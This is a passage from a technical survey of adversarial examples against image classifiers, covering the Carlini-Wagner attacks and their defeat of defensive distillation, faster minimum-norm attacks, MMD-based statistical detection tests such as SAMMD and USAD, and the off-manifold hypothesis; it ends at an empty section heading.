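The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 version of the attack eliminates pixels one at a time. It runs the L2 attack, then estimates how much each pixel's change helped lower *f* by multiplying the size of the change by the gradient at that pixel. It permanently restores the pixel with the lowest estimate to its clean value and repeats the process with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. Ranking pixels by the size of the change alone left 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

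The gradient of the L-infinity norm is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by nearly the same amount, gradient descent shrinks one while the other grows, then does the reverse. The L-infinity version of the attack therefore penalises every change larger than a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again.

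### The defeat of defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had proposed defensive distillation as a way to make any classifier more robust. It relies on a "temperature" *T*, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as *T* = 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives to each training picture.
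3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again at *T* = 100.
4. Use the second network at *T* = 1.

In the original tests on MNIST, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time succeeded 91% of the time at *T* = 1, 24% at *T* = 5 and 0.5% at *T* = 100.

The protection came from the size of the logits. During training, the second network's logits are divided by 100, so it learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. They are not divided when the network is in use, so logits that would have been 2, 1 and 0 are instead 200, 100 and 0. The second class then gets a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, near the limit of what a 32-bit number can represent. As a result, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss usually rounds to zero, which is a case of gradient masking.

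Carlini and Wagner computed the loss directly on the logits, bypassing the softmax, and found adversarial examples for every picture in all three norms. The distillation temperature *T* had no measurable effect on how far the examples were from the original pictures (a correlation of −0.05). The older L-BFGS attack also worked again once they gave it the logit loss or divided the logits by *T* before the softmax. FGSM still failed after the same division, and they could not explain why.

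Carlini and Wagner conclude that defensive distillation added almost no robustness. That conclusion is fair for MNIST, where the average L2 distance with random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10, however, it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, so the attack needed a perturbation almost twice as large, though still very small.

### Distances compared with other attacks

The table compares the L-infinity version with FGSM and iterative FGSM, using random target labels. For both FGSM methods, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. Each cell gives the largest change to any pixel value, averaged over successful attacks, followed by the success rate.

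| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM needs a perturbation about twice as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack does and still fails half the time. On ImageNet, a single step almost never produces one particular label out of 1,000. Most of the improvement comes from repeating the gradient step, since the iterative sign method is nearly as good as the Carlini-Wagner attack on the two smaller datasets. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the iterative method needed a smaller perturbation, 0.0078 compared with 0.0092.

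The L2 version differs more from FGSM. With the easiest target, FGSM needed an ε of 0.015 on CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that much gives an L2 length of about 0.83 before clipping, nearly five times the Carlini-Wagner attack's 0.17.

Carlini and Wagner also report that their attack does much better than DeepFool, an attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. Carlini and Wagner give DeepFool's average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 as 0.85. Rony and colleagues used another implementation on a network of the same design and got 0.18 for DeepFool and 0.15 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On ImageNet, DeepFool's perturbations were smaller, at 0.38 compared with 0.47, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. The original comparison therefore probably overstates the gap.

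A typical ImageNet picture needs changes beyond the lowest bit of each pixel value to receive many labels, although Carlini and Wagner write that they could produce any desired label by changing only that bit. Changing the lowest bit alters a pixel value by at most 1/255, or 0.004. In their results, the largest change to any pixel value averages 0.004 for the easiest labels, 0.006 for random labels and 0.01 for the hardest ones.

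### Where the examples end up

With κ = 0, the loss stops falling as soon as the target label has the highest logit, and the distance term pulls the image back towards the clean one. The result lies just past the class boundary, with the two highest logits almost equal, so neither class can have a probability much above one half. By contrast, the maxout network in the 2014 experiments was very confident in its wrong answers on FGSM examples. Since the logits are a linear function of the features, the features of Carlini-Wagner examples probably also lie near the border between two classes, away from the centre of either group.

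At the minimum, the slopes of the two terms cancel, so 2δ = −*c*∇*f* for pixels that are not fully black or white. Each of these pixels therefore changes in proportion to its effect on the logit gap. One with ten times the slope of another changes ten times as much, whereas FGSM would change both by ε. The total length of the perturbation also varies between pictures. A picture that starts near a boundary needs only a small change, so the lengths in a set of Carlini-Wagner examples show roughly how far each clean picture was from the target class.

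Carlini and Wagner also attacked an all-black image, looking for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each digit. None of the digits were recognisable in the resulting images. An earlier attack had produced recognisable shapes for 0, 2, 3 and 5, which suggests that those shapes appeared because its perturbations were larger than necessary.

#### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

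The attack treats pixel values as continuous, but a typical image file stores only 256 levels, 1/255 apart. If the clean image came from such a file, saving the altered image erases any change smaller than half a step. Dividing the average L2 distance by √*n*, where *n* is the number of pixel values, gives the size of a typical change. For random targets, this is about 16 steps on MNIST, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. Rounding therefore has little effect on MNIST but can remove much of the perturbation on ImageNet. An example that was barely past the decision boundary may then be classified correctly again.

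Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if the picture still gets the target label after its pixel values are rounded to the levels an image file can store. When rounding undoes an attack, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time to a neighbouring level, a search that never failed in their tests. FGSM with ε = 0.1 rarely has this problem because it moves each pixel by about 25 levels. A study of unrounded Carlini-Wagner examples may include pictures that would no longer fool the network if saved as image files.

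#### Raising κ

A higher κ moves the example deeper into the target class but requires a larger perturbation. Softmax turns a difference of κ between two logits into a ratio of *e*^κ between their probabilities. With κ = 5, the target class is at least 148 times as probable as any other. The same κ may not be comparable across networks, because some produce larger logits than others, as the distilled networks did.

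Confident examples also transfer better. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of examples that also fooled the other rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, reaching nearly 100%. Examples made on an ordinary network also fooled a distilled one, but nearly all of them did so only when κ reached 40. This was a second way to break the defence, without using gradients from the distilled network. Confident examples probably transfer better because the boundaries of two networks differ slightly, so an example just past one boundary may not have crossed the other.

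Raising κ makes the attack accept a larger perturbation to get a more confident error, so it behaves partly like a fixed-budget attack. Papers that use "the Carlini-Wagner attack" with different values of κ may therefore be studying quite different kinds of examples. *DASH* (2025), which combines several attacks into one, describes κ = 0 as the usual setting, but Carlini and Wagner later used higher values when they tested methods for detecting adversarial examples.

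### Faster minimum-distance attacks

The search over *c* takes most of the attack's time. Rony and colleagues removed it with Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which controls the length of the perturbation directly. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, then rescales the whole perturbation to length ε. If the current image already fools the network, ε shrinks by 5%, and otherwise it grows by 5%. Once the attack alternates between the two sides of the decision boundary, each pair of steps multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the perturbation slowly shrinks.

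DDN can use cross-entropy because it scales every gradient to a fixed length before stepping, so a tiny gradient at the clean picture doesn't shrink the step. A gradient that rounds to exactly zero would still be a problem. DDN also rounds the picture to 8-bit values in each iteration, so its final examples need no further rounding.

The table shows untargeted attacks on 1,000 pictures from each dataset. The Carlini-Wagner attack tried nine values of *c*, with up to 10,000 steps for each.

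| Data | Attack | Gradients per picture | Average L2 distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 54,007 | 1.396 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN | 1,000 | 1.424 | 15 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 36,009 | 0.154 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 1,000 | 0.148 | 48 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 21,309 | 0.469 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN | 1,000 | 0.362 | 1.6 hours |

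On ImageNet, even a 100-step DDN attack found smaller perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack and took under 10 minutes, although it failed on 0.4% of the images. When limited to 100 steps, the Carlini-Wagner attack had an average distance on ImageNet of 0.99 at best, more than twice its usual value. For targeted attacks on the two smaller datasets, the full Carlini-Wagner attack performed very slightly better than DDN.

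The ImageNet result shows that the Carlini-Wagner attack can produce perturbations much larger than the true minimum. Carlini and Wagner had reported an average of 0.32 on the same type of network, using the closest of 100 target labels for each picture. The pictures were different, but the gap suggests that the untargeted version often moves toward a class that isn't the nearest.

DDN works only for the L2 norm. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which extends the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. FMN again uses the gap between logits as its loss. It sets its first ε by dividing that gap by the size of the gap's gradient. The result would be the exact distance to the boundary if the network were linear. FMN then raises and lowers ε much as DDN does, but in progressively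 smaller steps.

Pintor and colleagues gave each attack about 1,000 passes through the network and tuned its settings for each image. On an undefended MNIST network, the median L2 distances were 1.49 for Carlini-Wagner, 1.46 for DDN and 1.41 for FMN. On an MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained on PGD examples, they were 4.22, 1.71 and 1.23, respectively. At this budget, the Carlini-Wagner attack alone would have made that network look more than three times as robust as it was. *HO-FMN* (2024) later tuned FMN further by searching over its loss, optimiser and step sizes.

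### Its standing in 2025 and 2026

The AttackBench comparison by Cinà and colleagues ranks attacks by a score called optimality. An attack scores 100% if, for every picture, it finds a perturbation as small as the smallest found by any tested attack. Among L2 attacks, DDN came first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it tied with APGD, a fixed-budget attack that was combined with a search for the smallest ε that worked. The L2 Carlini-Wagner attack was outside the top five, and its L-infinity version was among the five worst on CIFAR-10, with a score of 62.5%.

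The ranking partly reflects the rules, which allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. That leaves the Carlini-Wagner attack about 1,000 steps for its entire search over *c*, while most implementations default to 10,000 steps for each value of *c*. The ranking therefore shows how good the attack is when computation is limited, but gives little evidence of what it can find with more time.

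The attack's performance also depended on the software implementation. The table gives optimality scores for five implementations of the L2 attack, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and on one trained to resist attacks.

| Library | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| ART | 84.8% | 68.8% |
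| TorchAttacks | 65.3% | 84.4% |

DDN's best scores on these networks were 98.0% and 96.6%, so a good implementation of the Carlini-Wagner attack comes within about two points of it, even with the restricted budget. The weak scores have different causes. Cinà and colleagues found that ART computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which uses up the budget faster. The TorchAttacks version stopped after about 200 steps on the undefended network, although it had passes left. High reported robustness against "Carlini-Wagner" may therefore be partly due to the library used.

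Researchers still commonly use the attack as a baseline. *QShield* (2026), a paper on a defence that adds quantum circuits to a network, cites a 2022 source in describing it as one of the most effective white-box attacks for the L2 norm. The AttackBench results do not support that description when computation is limited. The attack's loss function has remained in wider use than the rest of the method. Cinà and colleagues list the difference of logits as one of the three losses that most current attacks use, and another is the rescaled version of it in AutoAttack.

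*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that every minimum-distance attack gives only an upper bound on the true minimum, because the attack may miss a smaller perturbation, so the paper combines several such attacks. Rony and colleagues had earlier found that, against Mądry's MNIST network, the average L2 distance was 2.08 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.84 for DDN. Taking the smallest perturbation for each picture from these two and DeepFool lowered the average to 1.69.

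## Statistical tests for a difference between clean and adversarial data

An attack turns a clean image into an altered one. Applying it to every image in the clean distribution produces an adversarial distribution, which depends on the attack, the network and the budget ε. For example, FGSM with ε = 0.25 moves MNIST digits by up to 7 in L2 distance, while the Carlini-Wagner attack moves them by about 2 on average.

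In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argue that an adversarial distribution must differ from the clean one. If adversarial pictures of cats had the same distribution as clean ones, the network would label them just as accurately. The argument is sound. If a network mislabels 5% of clean pictures and every adversarial one, the set of pictures it mislabels has a probability of 5% under the clean distribution and 100% under the adversarial one. But checking whether the network has mislabelled a picture requires the true label, which the network's operator doesn't have. It is much less clear whether a test can detect the difference from the pictures alone, or how many pictures it would need.

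### What "different" can mean

Suppose an image has a single pixel, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an attack with ε = 0.1 moves 0 to 0.1 and 1 to 0.9. The clean and adversarial distributions have no values in common, so a single sample is enough to tell them apart.

The clean and adversarial distributions are close in transport distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is only 0.1. The worst-case transport distance uses the longest move instead of the average. For a fixed-budget attack, it is at most ε in the norm that defines the budget, because moving each clean picture to its own adversarial version turns the clean distribution into the adversarial one without any move longer than ε. A minimum-distance attack has no preset limit, but the average transport distance still can't exceed the average length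 of its perturbations.

MNIST resembles the one-pixel example because most of its pixels are pure black or pure white. FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes many black background pixels to exactly 0.1, so a program could detect the altered digits by counting those pixels. Grosse and colleagues point out a similar sign in a malware dataset whose features are all 0 or 1, since FGSM produces fractions. Photographs have no such gaps between their usual pixel values. Two sets of clean photographs also normally share no pictures, so a useful test has to measure how similar the pictures are, not just whether any are identical.

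### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions through a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two pictures. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖₂² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical pictures and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. If *x* and *x*′ are independent clean pictures, and *y* and *y*′ are independent adversarial ones, then

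MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same.

In the one-pixel example with σ = 0.5, the average similarity is 0.568 within the clean distribution, 0.639 within the adversarial one and 0.589 between the two. MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 0.639 − 2 × 0.589 = 0.029. With σ = 0.05, the kernel assigns 0 and 0.1 a low similarity, and MMD² rises to 0.86.

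Neither number is enough to establish a difference, because two random samples from the same distribution also differ a little. A permutation test estimates how much difference to expect by chance. It pools the two samples, then repeatedly shuffles them, splits them into two sets of the original sizes and recomputes MMD. The p-value is the share of MMD values, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. The difference is statistically significant if the p-value is at most a chosen level, usually 0.05. At that level, the test gives a false alarm on two clean samples at most 5% of the time.

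Suppose the clean sample is {0, 1} and the adversarial sample is {0.1, 0.9}. The four values can form two pairs in three ways. At σ = 0.5, the original pairs give an MMD² of 0.029 and the other two ways give 0.011 and 1.58, so the p-value is 2/3. At σ = 0.05, the original pairs give a much larger MMD² of 0.86, but the others give 0.86 and 1.14, so the p-value is 1. Four values can never give a significant result, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/3. Larger samples make smaller p-values possible and increase the test's power, which is the share of adversarial batches that it flags.

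### Fifty examples were often enough

Grosse and colleagues ran this kind of test with a Gaussian kernel and 10,000 resamplings. They used MNIST, an Android malware dataset and a medical dataset with five measurements per blood sample. The table shows how many adversarial examples the test needed to detect a difference in all 200 repetitions. The saliency map attack changes only the few features that affect the label most. The last two attacks target models simpler than neural networks.

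| Attack | MNIST | Android malware | Blood samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Saliency map attack | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a support vector machine | 10 | 10 | not tested |
| Attack on a decision tree | not detected with 500 | 50 | 50 |

The attacks that were hard to detect on MNIST changed few pixels, with the saliency map attack altering 20 on average and the decision-tree attack altering one. MMD was 0.105 between clean training and test digits, compared with 0.14 for the saliency map attack and 0.10 for the decision-tree attack. For FGSM it was 0.281 at ε = 0.07 and 0.603 at ε = 0.275. Perturbations at ε = 0.275 are easy to see on a digit, so it is not surprising that the test could detect them too.

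Harmless changes to the digits also produced large MMD values. Mirroring gave 0.306, and blurring gave 1.021, well above the value for FGSM. MMD therefore measures how far the pixels have shifted, whether or not the shift fools a network. The experiment did not test random noise of the same size as the attack, which would have helped to separate the size of the shift from its effect on the network.

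Grosse and colleagues also ran the test one class at a time. An attacked 3 that the network classifies as a 7 can be compared with clean 3s, its original class, or clean 7s, its predicted class. They write that using the predicted class works better, but their table shows that the saliency map attack on MNIST took 100 examples to detect by predicted class and 50 by original class. The written claim seems more plausible, since the attacked digit still looks like a 3 and should stand out among 7s. But a clean 3 that the network mistook for a 7 would also stand out, so a test by predicted class partly detects ordinary errors.

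### The retest with a stronger attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack makes much smaller changes than FGSM at these budgets. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the MMD test with examples from their L2 attack. They found no significant difference with 100 images, or even with 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

The small size of the perturbations probably explains much of this. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the average perturbation had an L2 length of 0.17. Two unrelated pictures whose pixel values typically differ by 0.2 are about 0.2 × √3,072 = 11 apart. Adding a perturbation of length 0.17 in an unrelated direction changes their squared distance from about 122.88 to 122.91, so a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth suited to such distances gives almost the same similarity.

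The 10,000 adversarial examples came from the whole CIFAR-10 test set, so the clean sample may have contained the original pictures. If it did, the test was biased towards finding no difference, because each adversarial picture had a near-copy in the clean sample, which made the two sets more alike than two independent sets of clean pictures.

#### Detectors that judge one picture at a time

Grosse and colleagues had also trained networks with an extra class reserved for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner trained such a network on examples from their attack. On MNIST, it recognised 98.5% of new adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, for which Grosse and colleagues had made no claims, it could detect 70% only by flagging 40% of the clean pictures as well. If 10 pictures in 1,000 were adversarial, this detector would catch 7 of them and wrongly flag 396 clean ones.

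Another detector, by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, takes its input from the network's inner layers. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

Some of the success in detecting adversarial examples on MNIST came from a quirk of the dataset. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used principal component analysis, which breaks pictures down into patterns and ranks them by how much the data vary along each one. They found that the lowest-ranked patterns were unusually strong in adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this result and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always 0 in clean digits but slightly above 0 after an attack. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference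 using the same analysis.

One of the methods they tested runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and flags pictures whose outputs vary a lot. It caught 75% of the Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. This makes sense for examples that end just past a class boundary, where a small disturbance can change the label. These perturbations can therefore be detected from the network's responses, even when they can't be detected with a kernel on pixels.

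Attackers who take a detector into account can remove the traces it relies on, as Carlini and Wagner showed for all ten detection methods they studied.

### Was the test at fault?

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, a reply that first appeared in 2020, that clean and adversarial data do come from different distributions and that the earlier tests were poorly designed. They repeated the test with a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-10 pixels and confirmed that it failed to detect a difference. They blame this on the kernel, which compares images poorly, and on its bandwidth, which nobody had tuned.

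They also point out that adversarial examples may not be independent, as the permutation test requires. If an attacker makes four versions of each picture, a batch of 500 contains only 125 different originals. Its MMD then varies more by chance than shuffling suggests, so the test raises too many false alarms. But the measured dependence was modest. In the experiment with four versions of each picture, a standard dependence score was 1% higher than for clean pictures at a budget of 6/255 and 14% higher at 20/255.

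Their replacement, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), changes all three parts of the test:

- The kernel multiplies a similarity score based on the network's features by one based on the pixels. A small constant added to the feature score ensures that the test can, in principle, detect any difference.
- The test tunes the kernel's settings on part of the data, choosing those that make MMD² large relative to its random variation. It then uses the tuned kernel on the remaining pictures.
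- A "wild bootstrap" replaces shuffling. It multiplies the terms of the statistic by random numbers that are correlated with each other, which allows for dependence between the pictures.

SAMMD had the highest power of the tests compared on sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images with perturbation budgets from 6/255 to 20/255, and its false alarm rate stayed near 5%. It also worked when the features came from a different network than the one attacked.

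The reply does not overturn Carlini and Wagner's result for minimum-distance examples, because its "CW" attack uses a fixed L-infinity budget instead of minimizing distance. Even the smallest budget, 6/255, allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.3 on CIFAR-10, almost eight times the 0.17 above. The reply does show that a test using a Gaussian kernel on pixels can miss even these larger perturbations, so failing to detect a difference is poor evidence that two distributions are the same.

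Using features also changes what the test measures. Every successful attack moves the features, because the logits depend on them. If an attack moved the features of cat pictures exactly to where those of dog pictures had been, and moved as many dogs to where the cats had been, a test without true labels would find no difference. The test detects an attack when the features end up away from their usual places, or when the attack sends too many pictures to one class. Both depend on the network as well as on the pictures.

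### USAD: measuring spread and instability

Zhou, Tian and colleagues argue in *USAD* (June 2026) that even SAMMD measures the wrong kind of difference. MMD uses a kernel to map each picture to a point in another space, then measures the distance between the averages of the two distributions. Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial examples to differ from clean ones less in these averages than in how widely their features spread and how much the features change when noise is added. Their method, Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection (USAD), measures the spread and the change under noise directly.

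The variance discrepancy (VD) compares how spread out the features are in the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between different members. In the one-pixel example with σ = 0.5, where the feature is the pixel itself, the spread is 0.865 for {0, 1} and 0.722 for {0.1, 0.9}. VD is the squared difference, 0.020. Both sets have an average of 0.5, so comparing their averages would not distinguish them. MMD can also detect such a change, since the squared MMD in this example is 0.029, but it may need more pictures to do so.

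The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) adds random noise to each image several times and computes the covariance matrix of its features across the noisy copies. PCD then applies the MMD formula to the matrices of the two sets. USAD combines VD and PCD, giving less weight to information they share, and uses a permutation test to determine whether the two sets differ.

The table shows the power of several tests against PGD examples with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. MMD-DUAL is a recent test that combines several kernels.

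| Test | 10 pictures | 20 pictures | 30 pictures | 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The power of the combined test, USAD, comes entirely from VD here, and VD alone detects mixed batches better. When only 10 of 50 pictures were adversarial, VD flagged 77.8% of batches and USAD flagged 35.0%. SAMMD flagged 5.2%, about the same as its false-alarm rate. The combination is more useful against attacks that VD detects poorly. Against FGSM at 4/255 on ImageNet, VD had a power of 51.6%, PCD 93.1% and USAD 96.6%.

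The results at a budget of 1/255 depend heavily on the attack and the dataset. The table shows power with 50 adversarial images, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The Carlini-Wagner attack again has a fixed budget.

| Attack | SAMMD, CIFAR-10 | USAD, CIFAR-10 | SAMMD, ImageNet | USAD, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.0% | 81.0% | 5.1% | 13.5% |
| BIM | 14.8% | 21.9% | 10.2% | 19.6% |
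| PGD | 19.2% | 66.3% | 9.0% | 21.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 14.7% | 52.8% | 5.5% | 64.0% |
| AutoAttack | 16.0% | 29.8% | 10.7% | 74.8% |

For USAD, FGSM is the easiest of the five attacks to detect on CIFAR-10 and the hardest on ImageNet. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 network with a vision transformer, USAD detected all five attacks 100% of the time at the same budget. Even for a fixed attack and budget, how much adversarial data differ from clean data depends on the dataset and the network.

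Tests with L2 budgets use perturbations closer in size to those that MMD failed to detect in 2017. On CIFAR-10, USAD had nearly perfect power at budgets of 64 and above. If that number is in units of 1/255, like the paper's other budgets, it corresponds to an L2 length of 0.25, not far above 0.17. But a fixed-budget attack can push an example deeper into the wrong class than a minimum-distance attack would, which may make its features easier to distinguish from those of clean data.

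### From a batch to a single picture

A test can distinguish a batch of adversarial pictures from a batch of clean ones very reliably, even when it can barely distinguish single pictures. Suppose a measurement averages 0 on clean pictures and 0.5 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If both kinds are equally common, the best rule for a single picture is to call it adversarial when the measurement is above 0.25, and this rule is right only 60% of the time. The average over 100 independent pictures of one kind has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the same rule applied to that average is right more than 99% of the time.

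Mixed batches weaken the inference further. VD flagged most batches in which 40 of the 50 pictures were clean, so a picture from a flagged batch may well be clean. A picture from an unflagged batch may still be adversarial, since USAD missed 65% of those mixed batches.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test checks for any change in the quantities it measures, so a positive result may come from a harmless change in the data rather than an attack. They report that batches with one such change were still easy to distinguish from adversarial ones. However, the limit on false alarms applies only if new clean images come from the same distribution as the reference set. Daytime photographs, for example, would be a poor reference set for a camera that also works at night.

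Even with a perfect reference set, an operator who divides a million clean pictures into batches of 50 and tests each batch at the 5% level will get about 1,000 false alarms from the 20,000 tests.

Grosse and colleagues recognised that their test could not judge single inputs, so they also trained a detector. Zhou and colleagues propose using USAD to decide which batches a person or a slower detector should examine more closely. Their statistics can also be split into contributions from each image, so that the most suspicious images can be checked first, but the guarantee on false alarms covers only the batch.

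## Where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold

A statistical test can show that adversarial pictures differ from clean ones without showing where the adversarial pictures lie. Many researchers think they lie very close to natural pictures, but off the surface that natural pictures occupy.

A 32×32 grid of random colours almost never looks like a natural picture, so natural pictures must take up only a tiny part of pixel space. According to the manifold hypothesis, they lie on or near a manifold, a smooth and usually curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixel values. Moving along the manifold turns one natural picture into another, for example by tilting a cat's head or dimming the light. Each independent change corresponds to one dimension of the manifold.

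The codimension of a manifold is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space minus the number of dimensions of the manifold. A line in three-dimensional space has one direction along it and two directions away from it, so its codimension is 2. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that a single class of CIFAR-10 images has about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the method. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the estimated codimension is more than 3,050.

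The off-manifold hypothesis holds that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, although close to it, and that networks fail there because all their training images come from the manifold, so training does little to determine their outputs elsewhere. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) traces the hypothesis back to Szegedy's group. Evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold does not by itself show that this is why networks fail on them, since random noise also takes an image off the manifold and usually leaves the network's label for it unchanged.

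### More directions, more room

Suppose all the training data lie on a line, with cats at −1 and dogs at 1, and the other coordinates are always zero. A linear classifier gives the position on the line a weight of 1, which is enough to label every training example correctly. Each training step adds a multiple of the input to the weights, so the weights on the other coordinates never change from their initial values.

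Let each of those leftover weights be 0.1. The distance from a cat to the class boundary is then 1/√(1 + 0.01*m*), where *m* is the codimension. With *m* = 2 it is 0.99, and the shortest way to the boundary runs almost straight along the line. With *m* = 3,000 it is 0.18, and nearly all of the movement is off the line. (Starting with smaller weights when there are more inputs, as engineers usually do, would limit this effect.)

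In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that a robust classifier must classify every point within ε of the manifold correctly. These points form a tube around the manifold, but adversarial training protects only a ball of radius ε around each training point. In high dimensions, the balls can miss most of the tube, because almost all of its volume is near its outer edge, and each ball reaches that edge only in directions perpendicular to the manifold.

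For a flat two-dimensional manifold in a *d*-dimensional space, their bound implies that the balls fill at most π/*d* of the tube, even if the training points form a grid dense enough for the balls to cover the whole manifold. With *d* = 100, the balls fill at most about 3% of the tube.

One experiment tested the effect of codimension using two parallel planes, one for each class, a distance of 2 apart. After adversarial training with PGD at a budget of 1, the network still had adversarial examples within that budget, and they became easier to find as the codimension grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors on the same data. High codimension therefore makes errors possible, but whether they occur depends on how the classifier labels the points between training examples.

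Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of FGSM perturbations for data on two concentric circles, one for each class, in spaces of increasing dimension. The table shows how many perturbations came within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. The last column gives the chance that a random direction would.

| Codimension | FGSM perturbations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
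| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, FGSM clearly tends to move examples off the manifold. At codimension 500, its perturbations are slightly less perpendicular to the manifold than random ones, so the angle alone no longer gives any information about the attack. The same problem affects measurements on real images, whose codimension is even higher.

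### Measurements on pictures

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far adversarial examples are from the manifold. A program generates one of their datasets, FONTS, by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. The dataset's manifold is known exactly because the program can generate every point on it. To find the point on the manifold nearest to an adversarial letter, they kept the typeface and the letter fixed and searched over the transformations.

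The point on the manifold nearest to an adversarial example was almost always the original picture. The example's distance from the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, which means the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The manifold of EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, is not known, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it around each picture by the flat space through the picture's 50 nearest neighbours. They got the same result.

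This supports the claim about position. But random noise on a 784-pixel image would also have about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional space, so the near-perpendicular direction is not specific to attacks. They used PGD with ε = 0.3 and stopped the attack as soon as the label changed. They report that their conclusions also held for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

#### Likelihood

PixelDefend, which Yang Song and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses PixelCNN to estimate how likely a picture is. PixelCNN is a generative model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and the product of the predicted probabilities is the likelihood of the whole picture. Adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures tended to have lower likelihoods than clean ones, as one would expect if they lay away from the data. PixelDefend tries to repair an attacked picture by looking for a more likely one nearby.

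A generative model's likelihood is a poor measure of distance from the manifold, so a low likelihood is weak evidence that an image lies off it. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that several kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test pictures. The repair also failed against a stronger attack, which Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed to take it into account and which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

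#### Local intrinsic dimensionality

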